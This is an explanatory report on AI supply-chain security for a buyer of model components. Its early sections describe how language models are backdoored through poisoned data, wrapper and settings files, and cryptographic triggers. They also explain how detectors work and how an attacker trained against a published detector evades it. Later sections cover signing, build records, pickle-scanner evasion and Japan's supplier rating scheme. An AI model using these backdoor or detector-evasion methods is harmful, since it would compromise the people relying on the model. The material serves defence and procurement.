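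All the language models in these experiments were small, and the researchers built the poisoned data themselves. The clean data usually had to resemble the poisoned data closely to activate the backdoor, but buyers normally do mix similar data. The booking company's contractor could supply conversations that seem harmless in a trial, and the fine-tuning firm could then activate the backdoor by adding its own clean conversations about appointments. The finished model therefore needs testing even if each dataset has already been tested. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso et al., 2026) also showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

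### Files that are harmful only together

A model usually comes with a wrapper script, which turns the user's message into a prompt and tidies up the reply, and a settings file that tells the script how to do this. Arif, Lou and Zheng (2026) showed in *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* that an attacker can split a harmful function between these two files without changing the model's weights. They hid a marker in the wrapper and put matching cryptographic codes in the settings file. The wrapper changed the model's finished reply only when the marker and codes were both present and matched.

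The attack was tested on fifteen models. In the five examined most closely, the change was visible in 91 to 100% of replies. After defences were applied, including scanners for the wrapper and the settings file, it was still visible in 68 to 82%. A digital signature covering only the model didn't stop the attack, but one covering the whole bundle would.

The number of models tested adds little to this result, because the wrapper acts after the model has finished and would work much the same with any of them. The attacker also needs a way to put a secret key on the computer where the wrapper runs. The researchers made only harmless changes, such as adding a banner, but the same method could replace a clinic's phone number in the booking assistant's replies. A laboratory that tested the weights alone would find nothing wrong. This backdoor is in readable code rather than in the weights, so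 a reviewer who examined the files together could find it.

### What detectors can find

The longest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. Starting in 2019, teams competed to tell clean models from poisoned ones. Reese and colleagues report that statistical analysis of weights was fast but much less effective on large models than on small ones. Trigger inversion needed far more computing and was arguably the most successful method. Detectors built for images often failed on text, and detecting backdoors in large language models was still an unsolved problem when the programme ended.

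Detectors for language models have since improved. In February 2026, Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced a scanner for open-weight models. According to The Hacker News (2026), the scanner extracts memorised text from a model and picks out suspicious fragments. It then scores each fragment by how far it produces the typical signs of a trigger, such as unusual patterns in the model's attention to its input, and returns a ranked list of possible triggers.

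*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that a scanner detected 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produce a fixed output, and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also found a working trigger in most of the six models that wrote insecure code, a harder case because the output varies. The largest model tested had 14 billion weights.

This is an impressive result, but 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. If the true rate were 20%, the scanner would still have about a one in eighteen chance of raising no false alarms on 13 clean models. The rate matters a great deal when scanning a whole model hub. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor and the scanner wrongly flagged 5% of clean ones, it would raise nearly sixty false alarms for each backdoor it found. The scanner also needs the model files, so a customer who only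 sends requests to a provider cannot use it.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that its method worked on all eight backdoored models it examined, four of which came from other developers. After training has made two models as similar as possible, the method looks for groups of prompts on which their internal activity still differs. One backdoor was triggered by an obsession with Harry Potter, and the method distinguished this from ordinary mentions of Harry Potter and from obsessions with other fiction. Because the method ranks groups of prompts, it can find a trigger only if someone has included a suitable group, which is easier for a broad topic than for three arbitrary tokens.

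Khilar's method does not run the suspect model. It compares the model's weights with those of the trusted base model and several clean fine-tuned versions to find the token for which the changes are unusually large. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, its top candidate out of roughly 50,000 tokens was part of the real trigger. Inspecting weights can therefore reveal some backdoors, but all the models had fewer than half a billion weights, and the method needs a trusted base model for comparison. Khilar also cites a different weight-based detector that separated clean from poisoned models perfectly at 1.5 billion weights but did little better than chance at 7 billion.

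More worryingly, when Khilar played an attacker who knew the method and added the detector's score to the training as a penalty, the detector did not name the trigger in any of the eight resulting models. The backdoors still worked every time, and accuracy on normal questions did not change. Traces of the trigger remained in certain layers of the models, so a detector that returned several candidates might still find it, but Khilar did not measure how many false alarms that would cause. A published detector used as an entry test could therefore lose much of its value once attackers have studied it.

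*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored* compares detection methods on one benchmark that includes a backdoor designed to evade detection. Some methods could flag a poisoned model, but none reliably revealed what the backdoor was. A warning may be enough for a buyer who can choose another model, but it is a poor basis for accusing a vendor, because models also develop accidental triggers. Reese and colleagues give the example of an image model that learns to associate cows with grass. They found that attackers could exploit such shortcuts much as they exploit planted backdoors.

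A buyer may prefer to repair a backdoored model rather than discard it, but Reese and colleagues call complete removal of backdoors an unsolved problem. In some tests, specialised retraining has reduced backdoors without knowledge of the trigger. A buyer could also monitor the model while it runs. In controlled experiments that *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity detected almost perfectly when it was about to misbehave. The buyer would need access to that activity, and the warning would come only once the trigger had appeared.

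### Backdoors that no test can find

Some backdoors are undetectable if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a malicious trainer could use a digital signature scheme to add one to any model. The altered model misbehaves only when the input carries a valid signature, which nobody can produce without the attacker's secret key. A tester who can only send inputs and read outputs therefore has no practical way to find the backdoor.

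They also constructed backdoors that remain hidden from a tester who has the weights and the training data. This stronger result covers only certain simple kinds of model, in which training starts from random numbers that the attacker secretly controls. It rules out a general test that could certify any model as free of backdoors. It does not show that every backdoor in a modern language model is undetectable, and the detectors above do find some.

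The result matters most when the vendor is dishonest. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that an outsider who can only insert mislabelled examples into the training data cannot achieve the same secrecy. For the backdoor to work, the model must learn from those examples which inputs count as triggers. A defender who has the weights and as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same training and learn the same rule. The attacker cannot prevent this by choosing a rule too hard for the defender to learn, because the model could not have learned it either.

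Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The attack and the defender's reconstruction both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and both did no better than chance when the rule was based on a hard cryptographic problem. The argument does not cover attackers who edit the weights or carefully optimise the poisoned text. It also assumes the defender already has examples of inputs that set off the backdoor. An investigator may have them after an incident, but a buyer deciding whether to accept a model usually has none.

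### How far the laboratory evidence reaches

Nearly all this evidence comes from models that researchers poisoned themselves, and none of the six supplier attacks compared earlier used a poisoned model or dataset. Planting a backdoor takes more preparation than using a stolen key, and it benefits the attacker only if someone later uses the model for something valuable. Most criminals therefore have little reason to plant one, but a government that wants lasting access to another country's systems might have a reason to.

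Laboratory results probably overstate how well backdoor detectors work. Researchers usually test them on backdoors made with published methods, in models far smaller than the best ones now in use. A real attacker would choose the kind of backdoor that published detectors are worst at finding.

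## How can a buyer check where an AI component came from and whether it was altered?

A buyer who can't test a model for every hidden fault can still check who published the file, whether anyone changed it afterwards and sometimes how the publisher made it. These checks work on models as well as on ordinary software, but none of them shows how a model behaves. If the fine-tuning firm trained the booking assistant on poisoned conversations and then signed it, the signature would still be valid.

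### Hashes

The simplest check uses a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents. The common SHA-256 method always produces a hash of 64 characters, and changing a single weight in the model produces a completely different hash. The booking company can hash the model it downloaded and compare the result with the hash that the fine-tuning firm published. If they match, the company has the exact file from which the published hash was calculated.

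A matching hash does not show who published it. An attacker who can replace a model on a download page can usually also replace the hash beside it. A hash is therefore much more useful if it reaches the buyer by another route, such as the contract, or if the buyer saved it earlier. Installers can refuse any file whose hash differs from a saved one, which protects against a later swap. This does not help if the first copy was already harmful, because the installer will keep accepting that same file.

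### How a publisher signs a model and a buyer checks it

A digital signature links the hash to the holder of a key. Hugging Face has long let publishers sign uploads with a key they manage themselves, but few do. Chaudhuri, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) think this is probably because guarding a key for years takes work, as they write in *Securing the AI Software Supply Chain*, a paper from Google.

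Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025) put the share of signed models on the hub below 2%. In *Position: Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, they argue that attackers are already exploiting the lack of protection and that hubs should make signing a normal part of uploading. They built a signing tool on Sigstore, a free public service for signing open-source software. If the fine-tuning firm used it, the process would go like this:

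1. The firm's signing program hashes every file in the model's folder, including the settings files, and combines the results into one hash.
2. The program creates a pair of keys for this signature alone.
3. An engineer logs in with an existing account, for example at Google or Microsoft. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to that account and expires after about ten minutes.
4. The program signs the hash with the private key, which nobody needs again.
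5. The program enters the signature and certificate in Sigstore's public log, from which nobody can delete entries, and receives proof of the entry.
6. The firm uploads the model together with a small file that contains the signature, the certificate and the proof.
7. The booking company downloads everything and hashes the model itself. Its program checks the signature against this hash, and checks the certificate and the proof.
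8. The company confirms that the account in the certificate is the one it expects the firm to use.

The final step is easy to skip, but without it the other steps give almost no protection, because an attacker can sign a fake model with their own account and get a valid signature. If the attacker takes over an engineer's account instead, step 8 also succeeds. The false signature then appears in the public log, but the firm can find it only if somebody there is monitoring the log.

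Meiklejohn and her colleagues respond to the objection that signing adds too much overhead by measuring how long it takes. On a powerful machine, their tool hashed and signed a 30-gigabyte model in about 1.5 seconds and a 2.3-terabyte one in 32 minutes, with hashing taking nearly all of that time. They also respond to the objection that AI tools are still changing too fast for a standard, arguing that hubs can adopt signing before the tools settle. This seems right, but the 2% figure suggests that publishers will sign only if it takes almost no effort.

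Some large publishers have begun signing their models. Nvidia signs those in its own catalogue, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), but operators still have to set up the check on downloads by hand. Many presumably don't, so the signatures don't protect them.

### Records of how a file was made

A signature shows who approved a file, but not what went into it. A publisher can provide that information in a signed build record. The main framework for these records is SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), a SLSA record contains the identity of the build system, its instructions and settings, and the hashes of the components it used.

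The SLSA build levels describe how hard the record is to fake. At level 1 a record exists, but the developer may have produced it on a laptop and need not have signed it. At level 2 a hosted build service generates and signs the record. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from each other and keep the signing key out of reach of the project's own build commands, so even someone who controls the project cannot easily forge a record. Newer source levels cover how a project controls changes to its code.

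A level 3 record can be accurate even when the component it describes is malware. If the build instructions point to an attacker's code, the build service builds that code and signs an accurate record of doing so. The record therefore helps a buyer only if the buyer compares it with what it should contain, above all the address of the genuine source code.

For models, the record is weaker evidence. Cesarano and Monperrus point out that an attacker who has broken into a training cluster can plant a backdoor and still obtain a valid record of the training run. The buyer has to trust whoever signed the record instead of the file.

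### Rebuilding the file

With ordinary software, an outsider can check the publisher's account of how a file was built by repeating the build. If the same source code produces exactly the same file, nobody tampered with the build. This check doesn't rely on the publisher's signature. Liu and Tsai (2026) report in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that it now works for more than 96% of the packages in Debian, a widely used version of the Linux operating system.

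Repeating the process and comparing hashes does not work for training, because computers round after each calculation and the order of additions therefore matters. In the usual number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits a long sum into parts and may combine them in a different order each time. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that these tiny differences compound over millions of training steps, so the same procedure on the same machines produces different weights. If the booking company repeated the training and got a different hash, it could not conclude that the model had been altered. Developers can force a fixed order, which slows training, but an outsider would also need the same chips and software, all the training data and the money to train the model again.

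Cesarano and Monperrus suggest rebuilding only the steps that give the same result each time, such as cleaning the data or converting the file. Training would then be the only step a buyer has to take on trust. Special hardware could sign a statement of what ran during training, but nobody yet does this for the largest training runs.

Even a finished model's conversion to another format is hard to check. People who run models on their own computers mostly use compressed copies, often in a file format called GGUF. Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF collections on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no weights, and none of the other 198 recorded everything needed to rebuild the file and check it, although the original weights and other input data were available for 148 of them.

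This zero is not directly comparable with Debian's 96%, because GGUF has no field for details such as the compiler, so every file was bound to fail that part of the test. The researchers then tried to rebuild eight files from four of the collections, all by one publisher. The information on the model pages was enough to rebuild only one. When they supplied the missing details, seven came out identical on a standard PC processor. One missing detail was a compiler setting that determines how some calculations are rounded, and fixing it had no measurable effect on the model's quality. Publishers could therefore close most of this gap with little effort, at least for recent files.

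A developer's signature covers the original weights but not the compressed copy, which usually comes from somebody else. That person can sign the copy, but could just as easily sign one with a backdoor. A buyer who rebuilds the copy to check it can't accept a near match. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could alter up to about 0.2% of the weights and stay within the differences that untampered rebuilds on different computers produce. Their statistical test missed a carefully targeted change entirely.

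### Bills of materials and the origin of data

A bill of materials helps mainly after something has gone wrong. When researchers find a flaw in a library, a company with a software bill of materials (SBOM) for each of its products can search them for the library's name. Chaudhuri and colleagues give the example of Log4j, a Java library with a severe flaw that was sometimes twelve layers down in a program's dependencies. But the vendor writes the list, so a buyer with an unsigned list has only the vendor's word for what it says, and even a signed list can be incomplete.

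An AIBOM also has to list models and datasets, and the origin of data is harder to record than that of code. Programmers normally keep code in a system that stores every change with its author and date, but a web page or data feed can change without a new version number. Cesarano and Monperrus add that a data vendor may change its cleaning procedure without telling anyone, and that nobody can reconstruct the earlier state unless the buyer recorded it at the time. Chaudhuri and colleagues note that removing duplicates, filling gaps from another source or adding synthetic examples each creates a new dataset, so a full record must include each of these steps. For the booking company's conversations, the record would also have to cover the freelancers who labelled them.

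The Coalition for Secure AI recommends a manifest that lists each source's exact version and place of origin, the hashes and contents of the data, and every processing step. Few publishers disclose this much. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 Hugging Face models in which only 14% disclosed their training datasets and 32% specified a licence. For most models, an outsider writing an AIBOM would therefore have to omit the training data, which is the most important part.

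The two main SBOM formats, CycloneDX and SPDX, can now describe models and datasets, but official guidance on what an SBOM must contain is further behind. In 2021 the US government set minimum contents for software SBOMs, including the supplier, the name and version of each component, and how the components depend on each other. In August 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA proposed adding each component's hash and licence. A vendor could fill in all these fields for a model without mentioning any datasets. In 2025 the G7 countries' cybersecurity working group began considering what an SBOM for AI should contain.

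Some vendors will not publish their training data in any format. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that a developer instead publish a cryptographic commitment to the dataset, a short code that fixes its contents without revealing them. The developer could later prove that a particular document was or was not in the dataset. Creating a commitment to 100 million items took 96 seconds. They acknowledge that the proof covers only the committed dataset, and that a dishonest developer could commit to one dataset and train on another.

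### Safe file formats and malware scanners

These two defences protect the buyer's computer regardless of who made the file. Python developers have traditionally saved models as pickle files, which contain instructions for rebuilding the model. A malicious pickle file can run any program as it loads. The safetensors format stores only the weights and a description of their layout. According to *Learning From the Best* (2026), it was designed to avoid this risk. It does not protect against a backdoor in the weights or harmful code in a script that comes with them.

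Studies disagree on how far publishers have switched from pickle to safetensors. *PickleBall* (2025) found that 21% of models on Hugging Face were available only as pickle files, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded, and that people downloaded such models more than 400 million times a month. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) found that only 6.6% of models released with weights used safetensors. Together, these figures would leave over 70% of models in neither group, which is hard to believe, so the studies probably counted different sets of models or recognised the formats differently. The download figure is more useful to a buyer than either percentage because it shows that pickle was still in heavy use. Publishers who convert a model often leave the old pickle file beside the new one, so a buyer should check which file its software loads.

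Scanners look for known malware and for suspicious instructions in pickle files. They are well worth running on a hub with more than two million models, but a clean result is weak evidence that a model is safe. In February 2025 the security firm ReversingLabs described two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanner had missed. The attackers had deliberately broken the pickle files just after the harmful instructions. The scanner stopped with an error, but Python ran the instructions before it reached the broken part.

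### Which checks would have stopped LiteLLM's October release?

Version 1.107.0 of the gateway library LiteLLM is a hard test for these checks because an attacker redirected LiteLLM's own pipeline to a look-alike source repository, and the pipeline then "built, signed and published" the malware. The results below follow from what each check compares.

| Check | Would it have exposed version 1.107.0? |
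|---|---|
| Hash published with the release | No, it matched the malicious file |
| Hash saved from an earlier version | Yes, the installer would have refused the new file |
| Signature | No, it was genuine |
| Build record, checked for the official pipeline | No |
| Build record, checked for the source code | Only if it listed the look-alike repository |
| Bill of materials | No, but it would have helped find affected systems |
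| Safe model format | No, the malware was in a software package |
| Malware scan | Possibly |
| Rebuild from the genuine source code | Yes, the files would have differed |

The saved hash was the easiest effective protection. *LiteLLM v1.107.0 공급망 공격* (2026), a Korean summary of the attack, reports that it exposed people who installed the package without fixing its version and people who ran container images under labels such as "latest" or "main-stable" while the malicious images were up. LiteLLM had made its version labels permanent after the March attack, as Dholakia explains in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM*, but a label such as "latest" is meant to move to newer versions. A saved hash would not have helped a company that chose to upgrade that morning, because the company would have saved the hash of the malicious version.

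LiteLLM also began signing its container images after March and told users to check them with a public key fetched from its own GitHub repository. In October the attacker had owner-level access to that repository and could have replaced the key as well, but didn't need to because the pipeline signed the release anyway.

When LiteLLM announced the image signatures, it was still planning to add SLSA build records. If the October release had carried one, a buyer's chance of detecting the attack would have depended on what the record listed. The release process ran in one genuine repository and fetched the code from another, which the attacker had swapped for the look-alike. A record that named only the first repository would have looked normal, and SLSA does not require a complete list of everything the build fetched, even at level 3. If the record had listed the source of the fetched code,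 a program that accepted only "BerriAI" would have rejected "Berri-AI", though a person skimming the record might well have missed the hyphen.

*Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes two files in the package that run whenever Python starts. A library rarely has a good reason to include either, so a scanner could have flagged them. A scan would have mattered most to a buyer who installed the release immediately instead of waiting as PyPI advises.

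Rebuilding from the genuine repository would have given the strongest evidence, because it does not rely on LiteLLM's pipeline. Few buyers would do this for every update, but one independent group could do it for everyone and publish the results, as volunteers do for Debian.

The March attack would have been easier to catch. LiteLLM's *Security Update* describes the March versions as unauthorised uploads to PyPI, which means the official pipeline had not built them. A buyer who required a signed build record would therefore have rejected them. Cesarano and Monperrus, who wrote before October, cite LiteLLM as a case of a hijacked pipeline that issues valid signatures, but that description fits the October attack, not the March one.

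Since 15 November, LiteLLM has signed its images without a stored key, much as in the Sigstore steps above, so there is no long-lived signing key to steal. According to Releasebot's *liteLLM Release Notes* (2026), users now check that the certificate names a particular release workflow in LiteLLM's "project-releaser" repository, which the attacker altered in October. The certificate identifies the workflow by its address and branch, so if an attacker gained the same powers again and changed the workflow in place, the new check would very probably pass. Whether that can happen depends on how well LiteLLM guards its owner accounts and cancels exposed keys, which a buyer cannot learn from any file LiteLLM publishes.

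## How does a tiered scheme for rating suppliers work?

A buyer can learn how a supplier protects its accounts only if someone inspects the company. Japan is preparing a supply chain security (SCS) evaluation scheme to do this, in which companies earn three, four or five stars for the security of their own IT. METI and the government's National Cybersecurity Office set the policy in March 2026, and IPA, a government agency for information technology, runs the scheme. No company holds a star yet because IPA does not plan to open applications until March 2027.

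The March policy sets 26 requirements for ★3 and 43 for ★4, replacing the 25 and 44 in METI's 2025 interim report. IPA issued the basic rules of METI's scheme on 28 August and guides for applicants and assessors on 28 October.

### What the stars mean

The ratings start at three stars because IPA already uses one and two stars in SECURITY ACTION, a programme it has run since 2017, mainly for small firms. A company joins that programme by declaring that it has started taking security measures, and nobody else has to confirm this. From ★3 upwards, someone with a security qualification must check the company's answers. METI describes the three upper tiers as follows.

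| Tier | Attacks it is meant for | Requirements | Who checks | Validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ★3 | Common attacks that use widely known vulnerabilities | 26 | The company itself, with an expert's confirmation | 1 year |
| ★4 | Attacks on companies whose stoppage would badly disrupt the supply chain, or on information whose leak would do great harm | 43 | An outside assessor | 3 years, with a self-assessment every year |
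| ★5 | Advanced attacks, including unknown ones | Undecided | An outside assessor | Undecided |

METI regards ★3 as the minimum for every company in a supply chain and ★4 as the standard to aim for. A company must meet every requirement of its tier, so one that meets 42 out of 43 fails. ★4 includes the ★3 measures, and a company can apply for it without getting ★3 first.

Each higher tier in the EU's scheme assumes a more skilled attacker. METI defines ★3 by the attacker's methods but ★4 by the damage an attack would do, so a buyer can't infer from a ★4 rating how skilled an attacker the supplier could keep out. *サイバー対策の★取得、審査の手順書をIPAが公開 来年3月に申請受付* (春夏冬, 2026), a news report on the October guides, cites IPA as saying that ★4 covers advanced and unknown attacks, but METI's summary reserves those for ★5. A buyer would do better to rely on METI's summary because it sets a lower expectation of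 ★4.

For ★5, METI plans to have each company identify the improvements it needs based on its own risks, in line with international standards, and protect its systems with current best practice. The Daiwa Institute of Research, which published a guide to METI's scheme in June 2026 and sells advice on it, expects ★5 to start in the 2027 financial year or later.

At ★3 and ★4, every company works from the same list of security measures. METI's *サプライチェーン強化に向けたセキュリティ対策評価制度（SCS評価制度）に関するよくあるお問い合わせ（FAQ）* (2026) calls this a baseline approach, in which the designers pick the measures that work best against typical threats. By contrast, a company certified under ISO 27001, the international standard for managing information security, assesses its own risks and chooses measures to address them. METI considers the two approaches complementary. With a fixed list, buyers can compare suppliers easily and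 small firms don't need to know how to analyse risks, but the list may be a poor fit for a company with unusual risks.

### What a company must have in place

METI sorts the requirements into seven groups. Six follow the Cybersecurity Framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and the seventh covers supplier management. These requirements would mean roughly the following for the firm that fine-tuned the imaginary booking assistant's model.

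| Group | Example at the fine-tuning firm |
|---|---|
| Governance | A named manager is responsible for security, and staff have written rules |
| Supplier management | The firm knows which of its own suppliers handle customers' data and has agreed with each who does what after a break-in |
| Identification | The firm keeps a current list of its computers, cloud accounts and software |
| Protection | Staff use multi-factor login, and the firm installs urgent updates on time |
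| Detection | Somebody would notice a login from an unexpected country at 3 a.m. |
| Response | Staff know whom to call and who may disconnect a server |
| Recovery | The firm has backups and has tried restoring them |

Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone, so a thief needs more than the password. Measures like this suit ★3 because they are cheap and familiar. ★4 goes further into governance, supplier management, detection and incident response.

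Small firms may find the organisational requirements harder to meet than the technical ones. IPA has run a programme of security support services for small firms since 2021, and about 10,900 firms had adopted them by March 2026. IPA's *サイバーセキュリティお助け隊サービス（新類型）実証事業* explains that a firm using one of these services meets only some of the ★3 requirements, because many of them are organisational, such as writing a security policy. Some firms struggle to understand the requirements or to tell how far they already meet them. IPA is therefore testing a new kind of service, in which 15 providers guide small firms through the process.

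The criteria are detailed. For example, companies must install updates for severe vulnerabilities within 14 days. IPA revised the criteria in October. According to 春夏冬, the accompanying guides keep this deadline for vulnerabilities that criminals are known to be using, based on lists from public bodies such as IPA and the US agency CISA. For other severe vulnerabilities, a company may take longer if it has a plan and alternative protection in the meantime. This seems fair to firms that can't interrupt a machine at short notice, but it carries some risk because the lists cover only attacks that somebody has noticed.

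The scheme may not reach every level of the supply chain. During the public consultation on the draft policy, one respondent objected that buyers would have no direct responsibility for their suppliers' subcontractors, which could weaken control deeper in the chain. METI (2026) replied that the direct supplier would decide how far to apply the scheme to its own subcontractors. The booking company could therefore ask its data contractor for a star, but the contractor would decide whether to ask anything of the freelancers who label the conversations. This approach is practical, since the booking company has no contract with the freelancers, but it does not resolve the respondent's objection.

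### Applying for ★3

If the fine-tuning firm wanted ★3, it would go through these steps:

1. The firm decides which organisation will hold the star and which systems the assessment will cover. The holder is normally a whole company. A single division or a group of companies can also apply if the person who checks the application agrees that this makes sense.
2. The firm compares its systems and procedures with the 26 requirements and enters the results in a spreadsheet from IPA. It may ask an expert for help.
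3. An expert checks the spreadsheet for gaps and implausible answers, and signs it if the firm meets every requirement.
4. The firm saves the signed spreadsheet as a PDF and stores it with its hash.
5. The firm's management formally declares that the firm meets all the requirements.
6. The firm applies to IPA.
7. IPA checks the application and, if it finds nothing wrong, enters the firm in a public register.

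The scheme limits which systems a company can choose in step 1. It covers servers, staff computers and phones, cloud services, and network equipment such as routers. A company must include any web or mail server open to the internet. Factory control systems and the products a company sells are outside the scheme, but the company must be able to explain where they connect to systems the scheme covers.

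The expert in step 3 must hold a recognised qualification, such as Japan's registered information security specialist or the international CISSP, and take a course on the scheme. The expert can be an employee of the company, and may help with the self-assessment before confirming it. IPA examines the application but does not visit the company, which could therefore get ★3 without any outsider seeing its computers.

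★3 is still better evidence than an ordinary questionnaire because a named professional has confirmed the firm's answers, and IPA can investigate that person if the answers turn out to be false. During an investigation, IPA can also compare the file with the hash from step 4 to see whether anyone has changed the answers since the application. This works only if IPA or somebody else outside the firm also has the original hash.

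A ★3 rating lasts a year. To renew it, the firm must update its self-assessment, have an expert confirm it again and submit it before the year is up.

### Applying for ★4

An application for ★4 also begins with a self-assessment and a declaration by management. The firm then sends both to an IPA-approved assessment body, which carries out three checks.

In the document check, the assessor reads only the spreadsheet. Most of the evidence comes from the next stage, the site visit, when the assessor interviews staff and looks at documents, records and the screens of actual devices. The visit can take place online if both sides agree on confidentiality and how to communicate. An assessor normally visits only one site, so they might see the fine-tuning firm's office but not its training machines.

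The third check is a technical test of a single criterion. Network devices on the boundary with the internet must have no vulnerability that scores 7.0 or more on CVSS, a common ten-point severity scale. An approved tester scans the firm's routers, firewalls and VPN devices (which let staff connect from outside) by sending simulated attack traffic over the internet. For TCP, the main protocol for internet connections, the scan covers all 65,535 ports (numbered entry points). For UDP, a simpler protocol, it covers the 100 most common ports and any others the firm knows it uses.

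The test addresses a serious danger, since an intruder who takes over a VPN device can go on to attack everything behind it. However, it does not cover the machines behind the boundary, and for the other criteria the assessor relies on documents, interviews and what the firm shows on its screens. In some cases the firm can submit evidence instead of undergoing the scan, for example if an approved tester did an equally thorough scan within a month of the start of the document check.

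If the assessor finds a fault, the firm has one month to correct it and report how it did so. A firm that fails must wait three months before it can ask for another assessment. A firm that passes takes the assessor's report to IPA, which enters it in the register.

A ★4 rating lasts three years. Each year in between, the company assesses itself and sends the result to the assessor. If it changes the systems covered, or anything else that greatly affects whether it meets the requirements, the assessor has to examine it again. ★4 is the stricter tier, but its evidence can be older, because an assessor has to visit a ★4 company only once in three years, while an expert confirms a ★3 company's answers three times in that period.

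The assessor's independence matters more at ★4 because buyers will rely on it more. The company under assessment pays the assessor. The Daiwa Institute warned in June of conflicts of interest, because the scheme did not necessarily prevent one business from advising and assessing the same company. The basic rules that IPA issued in August for METI's scheme require ★4 assessors to avoid such conflicts but do not list consultancy as one. IPA's own staff may not give applicants individual help. EU law is more explicit about consultancy.

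### Which tier to ask for

METI bases the choice of tier on a supplier's importance for data protection and business continuity, and on whether its computers connect to the buyer's. For each supplier, the booking company could therefore ask what would happen if the supplier leaked the information it holds or stopped work, and whether an intruder could get from the supplier's systems into the booking company's.

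Suppose the labelled conversations came from real patients. If the fine-tuning firm leaked them, strangers could read about people's illnesses and hospital appointments, which is reason enough to ask for ★4. Continuity matters less here, because the assistant would keep running on its existing weights if the firm closed for a month. Continuity alone would justify ★4 for the cloud host, since nobody could book through the assistant while the host was down. ★3 would be enough for the firm that prints the company's leaflets, because it has no patient data or connection to the company's systems and would be easy to replace.

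These questions are about the harm to the buyer, so two customers can reasonably ask the same supplier for different tiers. The supplier will probably aim for the highest tier that an important customer wants. Because ★4 includes the ★3 measures, one ★4 assessment should satisfy both customers.

The scheme is voluntary, and METI's FAQ says that the buyer and supplier should agree on what role a star plays in their contract. A large customer that forces a small supplier to get a star may break Japan's competition or subcontracting laws, depending on how it does so. METI and the Japan Fair Trade Commission have published examples of how to ask lawfully. A ★3 rating lasts one year, so if the contract is longer, the buyer can require the supplier to keep renewing the rating until the contract ends.

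Although the scheme is voluntary, suppliers in some industries may in practice have to apply because their main customers all demand ★4. METI wants early use among car and chip makers, distributors and financial firms, and it also wants to promote the scheme in government procurement and critical infrastructure. Each public body will decide whether to require a star from bidders.

### The register and what happens after a false statement

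IPA's website will list the companies that hold stars, and those companies may use the scheme's logo. Buyers should still ask which organisation and which systems a listed supplier's star covers.

IPA can withdraw a star if a company made false statements or concealed information. It first investigates and, if necessary, gives the company a chance to respond. A company that loses ★4 cannot apply for it again for a year. IPA can also withdraw its approval of an assessment body for misconduct, after a decision by a separate committee.

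The basic rules provide for an investigation after somebody reports a problem but do not mention random checks. A false answer may therefore stay hidden until an employee complains or a break-in exposes it. This is a particular weakness at ★3, where the employee who confirmed an answer may be the person most likely to know it is false.

Even an honestly earned star does not guarantee that a supplier is secure. According to 春夏冬, IPA's guide for ★4 assessors says they check only some devices, procedures and criteria, so they do not confirm that every device meets the requirements. The basic rules of METI's scheme also say that the scheme does not guarantee that a holder's security measures are effective or lawful. The bodies that run the scheme accept no liability if a customer suffers losses after a break-in at a company with a star. The booking company would have to recover its losses from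 the supplier, so it still needs suitable terms in the contract.

### The first applications

In March 2026, METI expected applications to open between January and March 2027. IPA has since settled on March, and its head of the scheme discussed the preparations at an online seminar on 11 November (TECH+, *「SCS評価制度」の全体像をIPAが解説*, 2026). IPA plans to announce the approved assessment bodies, testers and training providers in late December and to publish the list of experts from January.

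*「SCS評価制度」★取得を目指すべきか 相談企業の7割が“様子見”する中、明日からできる検討の第一歩* (福澤, 2026) reports that 70% of the customers who consult the IT company SoftCreate about the scheme are waiting to see what happens. These customers were interested enough to ask for advice, so the share among all Japanese companies may well be higher. Waiting makes sense for a firm whose customers have not yet asked for a star, but if many firms wait, there could be a rush later. The Daiwa Institute thinks that few businesses can carry out ★4 assessments and that applicants may have to queue.

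A buyer who needs evidence sooner can use the published requirements as a checklist, as METI suggests. The fine-tuning firm could then answer the same questions for all forty of its customers, though at first nobody outside the firm would have verified the answers.

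## What would a general security rating miss in an AI component vendor?

A general security rating may cover most of what a buyer needs to know about an AI vendor. Ordinary security failures appear to explain all six of the supplier attacks compared earlier, and most criminals find it easier to profit from a stolen key than from a backdoor. Getting every AI vendor to protect its passwords and keys would probably prevent more harm than inspecting every dataset.

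Good passwords also help protect the models themselves. An outsider who wants to alter the fine-tuning firm's weights first has to get into the firm's storage, so a buyer can learn something about that risk from a rating of the firm's own computers.

### What basic controls could have stopped

Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme launched in 2014, is a good example of a standard for cyber hygiene. METI drew on it, along with the Japanese car industry's guidelines and other documents, when it wrote the requirements for its stars. Cyber Essentials has five groups of controls, which would mean roughly the following at the fine-tuning firm:

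- Firewalls: the firm blocks connections from the internet that it does not need.
- Secure configuration: it removes unused accounts and software and changes default passwords.
- Security update management: it installs fixes for serious vulnerabilities within 14 days and stops using software that no longer receives them.
- User access control: it gives people only the access their work requires, uses multi-factor login for cloud services and closes the accounts of people who leave.
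- Malware protection: it runs anti-malware software or allows only approved programs to run.

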